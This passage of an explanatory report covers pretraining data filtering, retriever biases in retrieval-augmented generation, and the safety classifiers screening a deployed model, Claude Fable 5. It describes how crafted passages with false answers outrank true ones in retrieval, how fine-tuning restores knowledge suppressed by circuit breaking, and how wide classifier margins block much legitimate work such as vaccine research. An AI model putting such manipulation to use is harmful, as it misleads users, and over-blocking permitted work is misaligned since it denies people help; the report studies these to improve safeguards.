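Li and colleagues attribute the result to how models store concepts. A model that rarely sees a concept tends to represent it in a direction that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it damages those too. With more examples, the concept gets a more distinct direction. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the model's activations after it was trained on 4chan posts. But when those posts made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

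The experiment gives developers a reason not to remove every toxic page, but it doesn't justify adding 4chan to a large model's training data. The right amount may differ at other scales. The benefit also depends on the later adjustment, and anyone who obtains the model without it will have a more toxic model.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Filters for weapons-related science aim more narrowly to keep the model from learning certain facts. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried six ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written policy gave the best F1 score, 0.96, but was too expensive to run on a whole training set. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94 and became the main filter.

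These scores, which came from documents that language models wrote for the test, didn't predict how well a filter would work in practice. When the researchers used the small classifier and the prompted Claude model in sequence, the resulting model answered dangerous questions slightly better than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents.

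Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to such weapons, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points, which is the "33%" reduction that Chen and colleagues report. Scores for general knowledge, chemistry and biology, code and prose didn't drop significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy. The filtered and unfiltered training sets had the same number of documents, so the drop wasn't simply due to having fewer documents. The team doesn't report what share of documents the filter removed, so it's impossible to tell how much harmless science it removed.

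In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got a much larger effect with a more aggressive filter. They used a language model to extract key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Any training document containing at least two of these terms was a candidate for removal. An optional second stage ran the candidates through a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents and kept those classified as harmless.

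The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the keywords, which was 8.42% of documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a final stage on more specialised data. The weaker version used the classifier in the final stage only, and removed 4.96% of documents there. The classifier therefore let through nearly half of the final-stage documents that the keywords flagged. Judged against the classifier, the strong filter has many false positives.

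O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the biology part of WMDP, but they found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran another test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

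The paper reports no apparent net loss in abilities outside biology, including general knowledge and common-sense reasoning, but these are the abilities a filter for biological terms is least likely to harm. It acknowledges that removing so much text may affect models in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

Filtering's main advantage over other safeguards was that the removed knowledge was harder to restore. The researchers compared it with circuit breaking, which suppresses knowledge after pretraining by scrambling the model's internal activations on dangerous subjects. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering at first, but it left the knowledge in the model, and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text brought it back. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This resistance matters most for models that anyone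 can download and modify.

### When the missing facts are in the prompt

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using facts it later reads in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Although they lacked the facts, they still had the general reading ability that the developers had tried to preserve.

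Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the prompt contained dangerous text, because it also disrupts how the model processes that text. Combining the two methods partly offset the weaknesses of each, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

How serious this is depends on what the attacker already has. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model. A capable model might still help by explaining the paper or connecting it with others, which a multiple-choice test about one abstract doesn't measure.

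### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or drop each document whole. If a biography of an accordion maker has two paragraphs about the tuberculosis that killed him, a filter for medical text must either keep those paragraphs or discard the rest of the biography with them. Rathi and Radford (2026) avoided this choice in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by filtering individual tokens.

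In one study, the models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology as a substitute test. A classifier used the words on both sides of each token to estimate whether it was medical, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version of the method, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model didn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them, so the model never saw them.

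The placeholder version had the larger effect. With it, the largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size.

The figure of 7,000 probably exaggerates the practical difference, because it measures the prediction of medical tokens, which the method prevents the model from learning. On two sets of medical exam questions, token filtering and document filtering both brought scores close to chance. On open questions, models trained with token filtering gave far fewer correct answers than those trained with document filtering, and one response described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

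Token filtering also did less damage to other abilities. Rathi and Radford tested this on smaller models by varying how much text each filter removed. When models lost the same amount of medical ability, those with token filtering were better at biology. The largest models did slightly worse on biology questions and not noticeably worse on other subjects.

The method depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. When the researchers flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more tokens, but then the model gets somewhat worse at everything. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, so filtering may not keep getting more effective as models grow.

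### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering works well for medicine and biology but makes toxicity harder to control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because scientific expertise depends on knowledge, while toxicity is a propensity. Precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, and a model that never sees them can't easily work them out, but it can be rude without any special knowledge. The team also tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

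Rathi and Radford also tested the worry that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. They fine-tuned their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

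They explain that the model only has to notice unfamiliar words. This can't work for toxicity, because an insult often consists of common words that the model has seen in harmless sentences. It also works less well for distinguishing topics within medicine. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A model like that could refuse all medical questions, but it would be poor at deciding which ones are dangerous.

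Removing data is most promising when the harm depends on specialised facts, the developer can clearly separate those facts from other material, and there is no legitimate reason for the model to discuss them. Weapons-related biology meets the first condition better than the other two, since vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge. Toxicity meets none of the three very well, and a moderation model needs toxic examples to work.

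When knowledge has both good and bad uses, a developer can give different users different models. Rathi and Radford propose releasing a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. They found that a developer could add the missing material through further training, without starting from scratch. For models that stay on the developer's own servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to leave the filtered model as it is and let only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing facts.

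## How retrievers limit what a model can read

A retriever affects what a model can look up after training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's request and adds the best matches to the prompt. The main model can then use recent, private or obscure information that its training data lacked.

Suppose an accordion repair shop has an index of 100,000 passages from manuals and old forum posts, and a customer asks its assistant why the low notes wheeze. A typical system works like this:

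1. Before anyone asks a question, an encoder turns every passage into a vector, or embedding, which is a long list of numbers. The system stores these vectors.
2. When the question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector of the same length.
3. The system compares the question's vector **q** with each passage's vector **d**, often by cosine similarity, **q**·**d** / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖). This equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system ranks the passages by this score.
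4. A reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a passage together, may reorder the best 100 or so.
5. The system puts the top *k* passages into the prompt, and the main model answers.

Older lexical retrievers such as BM25 score passages by the words they share with the query. A dense retriever can match the query "wheeze" to a passage about leaking reeds even if the passage doesn't contain that word.

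Retrieved passages usually help. In *Who Benefits from RAG?*, Dehghan and McDonald (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles about cities, given the articles' titles. They scored each article with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of its wording appears in the same order in the real article. Adding ten retrieved documents to the prompt raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score from 21.8 out of 100 to between 28.4 and 29.0, depending on the retriever.

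Nothing in the prompt indicates that lower-ranked passages exist. A reranker can move the passage that explains the wheeze into the top *k* only if the first ranking put it among the 100 candidates. If the passage is missing from the prompt, the main model may answer from its training, and the customer can't tell whether the shop's manuals lacked the answer or the retriever missed it.

Raising *k* lets more passages through, but *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that long prompts can make answers worse, and treats 5 to 50 passages as a practical range. It also cites a proof that, for any fixed vector length, there are sets of top-*k* results that no retriever with one vector per passage can return, however well it is trained.

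### Retrievability

Search engineers usually ask whether a query returns good documents. In *Retrievability*, Azzopardi and Vinay (2008) proposed also asking how easily people can reach each document through the system. *Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation* (2023) writes their measure for a document *d* as

*r*(*d*) = Σ<sub>*q*</sub> *o<sub>q</sub>* · *f*(*k<sub>dq</sub>*, *c*)

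The sum runs over a set of queries. The weight *o<sub>q</sub>* can be the number of people who made query *q*, and *k<sub>dq</sub>* is the document's rank for that query. The function *f* equals 1 if the document ranks in the top *c* and 0 otherwise. If every weight is 1, *r*(*d*) is the number of queries for which the document ranks in the top *c*.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, summarises how unevenly a system spreads this visibility. *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies* (2024) explains that 0 means every document is equally retrievable and 1 means a single document gets all the appearances. With *N* documents sorted from least to most retrievable, the formula is

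*G* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (2*i* − *N* − 1) *r<sub>i</sub>* / (*N* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *r<sub>i</sub>*)

If ten queries each return two of five documents, and the documents appear 0, 1, 2, 7 and 10 times, the Gini coefficient is 0.52.

Such inequality isn't necessarily a fault. The original measure counts every query, so a document that answers nobody's question should score low. Still, *Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems Using Structural Equation Modelling* (2018) cites a finding that systems with more uneven retrievability tended to do worse on some measures of search performance.

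To find a retriever's mistakes, it's more useful to count only the queries for which a document is relevant. If an accordion repair guide is relevant to four queries and reaches the top *k* for one of them, its hit rate is 25%, even if queries about accordions are rare.

### A test for blind spots

Taghavi and colleagues built a large test of this kind from Wikipedia and the links between entries in Wikidata. They sampled 7 million Wikidata entries and kept those with an English Wikipedia page. For each entry, they used the opening paragraph of its page as the document and the entries linked to it in Wikidata as queries. A church might be linked to "Romanesque architecture", so a search based on that style should find the church.

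For each query, the retriever ranked a pool of 800 documents. One was the target, and the other 799 were random entries with no direct Wikidata link to the query. The target scored a hit if it reached the top 50. An entry's Retrieval Probability Score (RPS) is its average hit rate:

RPS<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) = (1/|*T<sub>x</sub>*|) Σ<sub>*t*∈*T<sub>x</sub>*</sub> Hit<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*, *t*)

Here *T<sub>x</sub>* is the set of entries linked to *x*, and Hit<sub>*k*</sub> is 1 if *x* reaches the top *k* for query *t* and 0 otherwise. Contriever, a widely used open retriever, averaged about 0.11. Random ranking would score 50/800, or about 0.06, so Contriever did less than twice as well as chance. ReasonIR, a larger retriever trained for harder searches, did much better, but entries in some regions of its vector space were also consistently hard to find.

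In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested Contriever on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, with an index of 2.7 million passages. Contriever found 41% of the relevant passages within the top ten, so its score of 0.11 doesn't mean that it misses 89% of relevant passages in real use. A version trained further on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries matched to relevant passages, found 71%.

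One reason for the difference is that each query in the RPS test is a vector made from another encyclopedia entry's opening paragraph, rather than from a question. For retrievers that produce a vector for every token, Taghavi and colleagues averaged only the vectors for the entry's name, whereas Contriever normally averages over the whole text. The test also counts any Wikidata link as a reason to retrieve an entry, but it's unreasonable to expect a retriever to find a connection based on a church's architecture if the church's opening paragraph never mentions it.

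In another respect, the test is too easy. A document that ranks 50th of 800 would rank about 62,500th in an index of a million passages with a similar mix. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing entries or retrievers under the same conditions than for predicting how often a search will fail.

### Predicting and repairing blind spots

Taghavi and colleagues trained small models, one for each of eight retrievers, that estimate an entry's score from its vector without running any searches. On entries held out from training, the correlation between predicted and measured scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. An operator could therefore look for likely blind spots before launching a system.

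The predictions are less precise when used to sort entries into low, middle and high bands. For Contriever, the model put 79.5% of entries in the right band, but most Contriever entries score low, so a model could do well on this measure by predicting "low" most of the time. Averaged over the three bands, the model correctly identified only 50% of each band's entries, compared with 33% for one that always predicts the same band.

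The repair method, ARGUS, picks out the names in each document and flags those with a predicted score below 0.3. For each flagged name, it retrieves two passages from a collection of Wikipedia opening paragraphs. It attaches this background text to copies of the document and adds the copies to the index alongside the original. For example, a document that mentions an obscure reed maker would gain a copy that also explains who the maker was.

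The researchers measured the effect with nDCG@5, which scores the top five results. A relevant document gets full credit in first place and less further down, and the score is the total credit as a percentage of the highest possible total. If only one document is relevant, the score is 100 when it ranks first, 63 when it ranks second, 39 when it ranks fifth and 0 when it ranks below fifth.

Adding background text raised nDCG@5 from about 13.5 to 16.9, an average gain of 3.4 points across eight retrievers and three difficult benchmarks. Gains averaged 6.1 points on one benchmark and 1.6 on another. When a language model instead wrote the background into a single new copy of each document, the average gain was about 2.1 points. This version makes the index grow less, but it lowered one retriever's scores on one benchmark.

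The evidence that ARGUS needs to target the hard-to-find names is weaker. With the retriever BGE-M3, it flagged 95% of the names in one benchmark, so targeting was almost the same as adding text for every name. The retriever ReasonIR allows a better comparison because ARGUS flagged only 57% of the names with it. On three subjects from that benchmark, ReasonIR scored 15.7 without added text, 21.1 with text for the flagged names, and a little under 20 with text for all names. Adding relevant background produced most of the gain, and targeting it helped a little more.

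### Short passages and exact matches

Fayyaz and colleagues tested which features of a passage make a retriever rank it highly. For each feature, they used facts from Wikipedia to build 250 pairs of passages that differed in little else. Retrievers gave higher scores to a passage if it was shorter, put the relevant sentence first, used the same form of a name as the question, or repeated the name, although both passages in these pairs contained the answer.

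They then combined the features to favour a passage that didn't contain the answer. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the wrong passage repeated the game's name and mentioned its reviews. The right passage named the publisher, but with several sentences about a Nigerian town before it and more after it. Eight retrievers chose the right passage in 0.4% (Contriever) to 8.0% (ReasonIR) of pairs.

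These figures are far below the 50% expected from guessing, but few real documents switch between unrelated topics, such as a Nigerian town and a video game, and then back again. In the part of the test closest to ordinary use, most retrievers scored passages containing the answer above similar passages without it. Contriever was an exception before it was trained on MS MARCO.

The test does reveal a weakness in representing a whole passage with one vector. Unrelated sentences dilute the relevant one, so a thorough manual that covers many faults can rank below a short post that repeats the word "accordion". Splitting documents into short passages should help, though Fayyaz and colleagues didn't test this.

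The same preferences make retrievers easy to manipulate. When the researchers added a false answer to the misleading passages, the retrievers they tested ranked those passages above the true ones every time. GPT-4o models performed 34% worse with the false passage than with no passage. With the true passage, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly.

### Familiar answers

Dense retrievers are usually adapted from language models, which contain a lot of factual knowledge. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested whether this knowledge affects the ranking. One question asked for the citizenship of Mukul Roy. The two passages were "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and the same sentence with "Bulgaria" in place of "India". A retriever that looked only for a statement of his citizenship should score them about equally.

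The researchers attached a word-prediction layer to each retriever to measure how strongly it favoured one answer before any search. For each retriever, they sampled 1,000 examples in which it predicted the recorded answer more strongly than the alternative. All eight retrievers preferred the passage with the predicted answer more often than the 50% expected by chance. DPR, the oldest design, did so in 62.5% of cases, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B in 94.6%. Stronger predictions tended to come with larger gaps in retrieval scores, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52.

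A harder test replaced the sentence about Indian citizenship with "Mukul Roy died in India", which doesn't answer the question. The retrievers still ranked this sentence above the one about Bulgarian citizenship in 36.6% to 65.0% of cases.

Favouring the sentence that names India would usually help a user, because the one that names Bulgaria is false. The preference is harmful when the familiar answer is out of date or is only one of several correct answers. For example, a search for disease treatments might return five passages about the best-known drug and none about the alternatives.

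Avigad and colleagues tested the second case on questions with several correct answers and a natural collection of passages. Every retriever they evaluated tended to rank evidence for answers it strongly predicted above evidence for other correct answers. This test is closer to real use than the template sentences, but familiar answers may also have more or clearer passages about them, which would raise their ranking anyway. The template test rules this out because only the answer changes. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the effect is real, though they don't show how large it is in ordinary searches.

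### Machine-written text

Earlier research found that dense retrievers prefer machine-written passages to human-written ones with the same meaning. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) investigated when this preference appears. They used two collections, SciFact (scientific claims) and NQ320K (general questions), in which a Llama 2 model had rewritten every human passage. They indexed both versions together and recorded which one ranked first.

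The table shows the percentage of queries for which the relevant human or machine version ranked first, before and after training on MS MARCO. In the remaining cases, the top result was irrelevant.

| Retriever | Collection | Before: human / machine | After: human / machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | SciFact | 27.7 / 22.7 | 24.0 / 31.0 |
| Contriever | NQ320K | 23.5 / 19.6 | 25.9 / 32.5 |
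| E5-Base | SciFact | 5.3 / 20.3 | 9.3 / 13.7 |
| E5-Base | NQ320K | 33.2 / 19.7 | 11.2 / 13.3 |
| AugTriever TQGen+ | SciFact | 21.7 / 24.3 | 3.0 / 6.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+ | NQ320K | 7.7 / 21.8 | 9.6 / 8.9 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All | SciFact | 24.7 / 22.7 | 3.0 / 6.3 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All | NQ320K | 10.6 / 28.4 | 8.7 / 9.2 |

The machine version did better in four of the eight rows before this training and in seven afterwards. Xion and Nejdl conclude that MS MARCO training consistently moves retrievers towards machine-written text, but that overstates their results. In three rows the preference moved the other way, and in one of those it switched from machine-written to human-written text.

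The training also badly damaged some of the retrievers. The AugTriever models ranked a relevant passage first for nearly half of the SciFact queries before training, but for less than a tenth afterwards. Contriever is better evidence because Xion and Nejdl used its standard public version and it still worked well after training. Its preference reversed on both collections.

Changing the training text could produce or remove the preference for machine-written passages. After training on human passages from NQ320K, Contriever put the human version first for 41.7% of queries and the machine version first for 14.6%. After training on the machine-written copies, it put the human version first for 22.1% and the machine version first for 36.7%. But three of the four retrievers trained on human text from SciFact still put the machine version first more often.

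This could lead to a loop in which retrievers trained on a web full of machine-written text favour more of it.

It is still unclear why retrievers favour text written by language models. One theory was that retrievers favour predictable text, which language models tend to write. Xion and Nejdl tested whether the passage that was more predictable according to a retriever's own encoder also got the higher relevance score. It did close to 50% of the time, as expected by chance, and sometimes less often.

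Length may explain part of the preference. The machine versions in NQ320K were about 13% shorter on average, and Fayyaz and colleagues found that retrievers favour shorter passages. But length can't be the full explanation unless training also made the retrievers more sensitive to it, because training changed the preference while the passages stayed the same. All the machine text came from one old model, so retrievers might treat newer models' writing differently.

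### Rewriting the query

Many systems have a language model rewrite the user's question before searching. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reduces retrievers' preferences for short passages, early answers, exact wording and repetition. The simplest method rephrases the question. HyDE has a language model write an imaginary passage that answers the question, then searches for passages similar to it. Query2Doc adds the imaginary passage to the original question.

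Simple rewriting seemed to work best. It cut the average bias score for six retrievers by 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02, compared with 20% for HyDE and 30% for Query2Doc. But it barely helped in the test that combined several preferences against the correct passage. The table shows how often three of the retrievers ranked the correct passage higher.

| Query | RetroMAE | Contriever | COCO-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
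| Original | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Simple rewriting | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Query2Doc | 2.8% | 3.2% | 18.0% |
| HyDE | 2.8% | 4.0% | 20.0% |

The bias score is a *t*-statistic, which divides the average difference between two passages' scores by its standard error. It can therefore fall because the differences vary more, even if their average stays the same. Suppose a retriever scores short passages 0.10 higher than long ones on average over 200 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The *t*-statistic is about 2.8. If rewriting doubles the standard deviation but leaves the average at 0.10, the statistic falls to 1.4 and the preference is no longer statistically significant.

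Goyal and colleagues think that simple rewriting mostly masks retrievers' preferences. To check, they measured how strongly retrieval scores correlated with each feature. After simple rewriting, the correlation with passage length fell by 10%, but the correlation with the answer's position rose by 373%, from a low 0.11, and the correlation with repetition roughly doubled. By this measure, rewriting masked the preferences related to position and repetition while making the retrievers more sensitive to both features.

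HyDE and Query2Doc only partly correct retrievers' biases. They made retrievers less sensitive to length and exact wording but more sensitive to repetition, probably because the passages they generate repeat words from the question. Both methods helped COCO-DR a lot in the combined test, yet its average bias score nearly doubled under HyDE, from 4.09 to 7.66. A developer who relied on that score would have rejected HyDE, the method that helped most.

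The best result in the combined test, a 26% success rate for COCO-DR, came from a version of HyDE that first trained the language model on the source document for each question. A real system can't do this, because it would have to know which document held the answer before searching for it.

HyDE may also make the preference for familiar answers worse. If the language model writes an outdated answer into its imaginary passage, the retriever will search for passages similar to that answer. Goyal and colleagues didn't test this.

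### Which groups reach the top *k*

Retrieval can help some subjects more than others. Dehghan and McDonald grouped Wikipedia articles about cities, geography and military history by popularity, subject age, article age and the first letter of the title. Two language models wrote articles from titles and titles from articles, with and without ten documents from one of three retrievers.

In every combination tested, the groups that gained most from retrieval gained between 1.4 and 36.7 ROUGE-L points more than the groups that gained least. The largest gap was between popularity groups in geography, when Google's Gemma model wrote titles using documents retrieved by BM25.

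Retrieval also changed the gap in final scores between the best and worst popularity groups. When Gemma wrote geography articles, the gap was 8.3 points without retrieval and 20.8 with BM25. The paper concludes that retrieval usually widens this gap, but the effect depends on the task. When the models wrote geography titles, retrieval narrowed the gap in 18 of 24 combinations.

Some of these gaps are probably noise. The geography collection had 144 queries, or about 36 per group. Grouping articles by the first letter of their titles should make little difference to scores, yet those groups differed by 7 to 12 points when the models wrote geography articles with retrieval. The popularity gaps of 15 to 21 points on the same task are more convincing.

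Dehghan and McDonald then looked at exposure, meaning a group's share of the documents in the top ten. In some combinations, groups with more exposure had better answers or gained more from retrieval, and in others they did worse. Dehghan and McDonald suggest that groups whose answers were poor to begin with had more room to improve, even with little exposure.

These correlations can't show whether exposure matters. Each is based on only four groups, and a random ordering of four items will match another ranking perfectly one time in 24. Exposure was also averaged over all queries, so a group could score highly because its documents often appeared in answers about other groups. A better measure would use the top ten results for each group's own queries.

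*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers controlled exposure directly. They used questions with two equally plausible answers, such as a man and a woman who had worked in the same occupation. They varied the chance that the document at each rank came from one group or the other, then counted how often the main model chose each answer.

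The balance of answers was roughly a weighted sum of the group balance at each rank. This sum predicted the results of new combinations in 17 of 24 settings. The weights differed between language models, and each rank mattered less as *k* grew. Some ranks had negative weights, so showing more documents from a group there made the main model choose that group less often. Equal numbers of documents from each group therefore don't guarantee balanced answers.

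Zhao and colleagues used these weights to choose relevant documents that would lead to more balanced answers, and this reduced the imbalance in most settings. The method is suitable only for questions where an even split is the right target. For most factual questions, it is better to make sure the relevant documents reach the top *k*, whichever group they belong to.

### Tools, summaries and memory

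An agent is a system in which the main model takes actions through tools, such as checking a calendar or ordering a part. Each tool has a description, and hundreds of descriptions can fill much of a prompt. To save space, a developer can put the descriptions in an index and have a retriever show the main model only the most relevant few for each task. The model then can't call the tools that the retriever leaves out. If it needs one of them, it may use a worse tool or tell the user that the task is impossible.

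These misses compound when a task needs several tools. If a retriever found each necessary tool 90% of the time, independently of the others, the agent would have every tool it needed for 73% of three-tool tasks and 53% of six-tool tasks. Letting the agent search again helps only if it detects that something is missing.

The retriever preferences measured on documents may also apply to tools. If retrievers favour short descriptions that repeat words from the request, a developer could get a tool retrieved more often by rewriting its description, without improving the tool. A test of a tool retriever should therefore check whether rewording a description without changing its meaning alters which tools the agent sees.

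Agents may also use a small model to summarise long web pages or compress earlier parts of a conversation. Unlike a retriever, which leaves each chosen passage intact, a summariser selects within a document and can introduce errors. Reducing a 20,000-word manual to 400 words removes 98% of the text, and the main model can't use the summary to check whether the missing text mattered.

Compressing a conversation is riskier because a small model has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what the user will ask next. Suppose a user mentions early on that their accordion spent ten years in a damp cellar, and the small model drops this detail. The main model might later recommend new reeds without suggesting a check for mould. If the full conversation were kept and the main model could search it, the model could recover the detail, but only if it had a reason to look.

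## How safety classifiers screen requests in deployed systems

After retrievers and summarisers have filled the prompt, a safety classifier can still determine which model answers it. Claude Fable 5 is an unusually well-documented example. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026 alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, which is available to a small group of trusted organisations. The classifiers therefore account for most of the difference between the two products.

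At launch, Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). The fallback model in Anthropic's apps was Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable public model. Anthropic argues that a fallback is far better for the user than a refusal. This is probably true for many questions, because someone asking about a drug's side effects doesn't need the strongest model available.

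One flag can affect more than one answer. According to Anthropic's help page, the app stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may cause another fallback, because the original request is still part of the conversation. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* describes a similar rule for programmers who have set up automatic fallback through the API. For about an hour, the system sends later turns, even harmless ones, straight to the model that took over.

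When programmers get a refusal instead of a fallback, the refusal usually carries a label for the policy area, such as "bio" or "cyber". Anthropic distinguishes these classifier refusals from errors caused by invalid input and from refusals that the main model writes itself. To a user, all three may look like Claude declining to answer, but retraining the classifier would change only the classifier refusals.

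### The safety margin

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, data theft | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until there are better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
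| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs | Allow |

Dual-use requests are hard to classify from their text. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own network, may send the same requests as a criminal. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation, but a request rarely proves either.

As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that this margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

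To see why this blocks so many harmless requests, suppose a classifier receives 100,000 biology requests, 20 of them harmful, and the operator can choose between two thresholds.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked, out of 20 | 16 | 19 |
| Harmless requests blocked, out of 99,980 | 1,000 | 29,994 |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | 1.6% | 0.06% |

The wide margin catches three more harmful requests and blocks about 29,000 more harmless ones, or nearly 10,000 for each extra catch. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of each error. If *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, an operator who wants to minimise the expected cost should block it when

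*p* × *C*<sub>miss</sub> > (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>block</sub>

where *C*<sub>miss</sub> is the cost of letting a harmful request through and *C*<sub>block</sub> is the cost of blocking a harmless one. If a miss is 10,000 times as costly, the operator should block anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. A request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless is still ten times over that limit. With these costs, the wide margin in the table is just worthwhile.

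Falling back to another model makes a classifier's wide safety margin easier to justify, because a user whose request is wrongly blocked still gets an answer from a fairly good model. The margin is harder to justify for users who need the strongest model and for programmers whose software receives a refusal.

In its post on the biology safeguards, Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier flagging content outside its intended scope. Virology is within that scope, so blocking a virologist who is developing a vaccine counts as a correct decision. Anthropic's false positive rate could therefore fall to zero while the classifier still blocked many legitimate researchers.

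The cyber classifiers on the later Claude Opus 5 give some idea of how much harmless work Fable 5's were blocking. They allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders often do, but still block searches of compiled programs, which are more useful to attackers. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic said it expected them to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The Opus 5 system card reports that they caught nearly as many harmful requests and blocked significantly less defensive coding.

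For the defensive coding test, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Using older models' traffic was sensible, because people who expect Fable 5 to block their work may stop sending it. But the result depends on which sessions the language model classified as defensive. Some of the reduction also comes from the decision to allow a type of request rather than from better detection.

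### Under 5% of sessions, but most biology requests

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average, and in the same post that most requests related to biology and chemistry would fall back to Opus 4.8. Both can be true because most people use Claude for other things. If, for example, 2% of sessions concerned biology or chemistry and 90% of those fell back, they would add only 1.8 percentage points to the overall rate. The average was accurate for users as a whole but would have badly misled a biologist deciding whether to pay for Fable 5.

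Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough, partly because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the way the outer shell of a gene therapy virus assembles, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

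Beneficial research can also look dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocked every request about isolating toxins would have blocked that work, but one that allowed them all would also have helped poisoners.

Anthropic's main solution is to vet people as well as requests. Its launch post announced a program that would give selected biology researchers access without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that the company is refining its safeguards using "trust signals" from users' accounts, but doesn't specify what they are. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted access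 to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners.

Vetting supplies information that the text of a request lacks, but legitimate researchers have to apply and wait. Anthropic planned to start its biology program with only a small number of people.

### One model name, several services

Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters and fallbacks several times in its first two months.

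| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch, with most biology and chemistry requests falling back to Opus 4.8 |
| About June 11 | Requests about building frontier language models begin to fall back visibly |
| July 1 | A new cyber classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests |
| July 24 | Blocked biology requests go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8 |
| August 6 | A retrained biology classifier causes about 85% fewer biology fallbacks |

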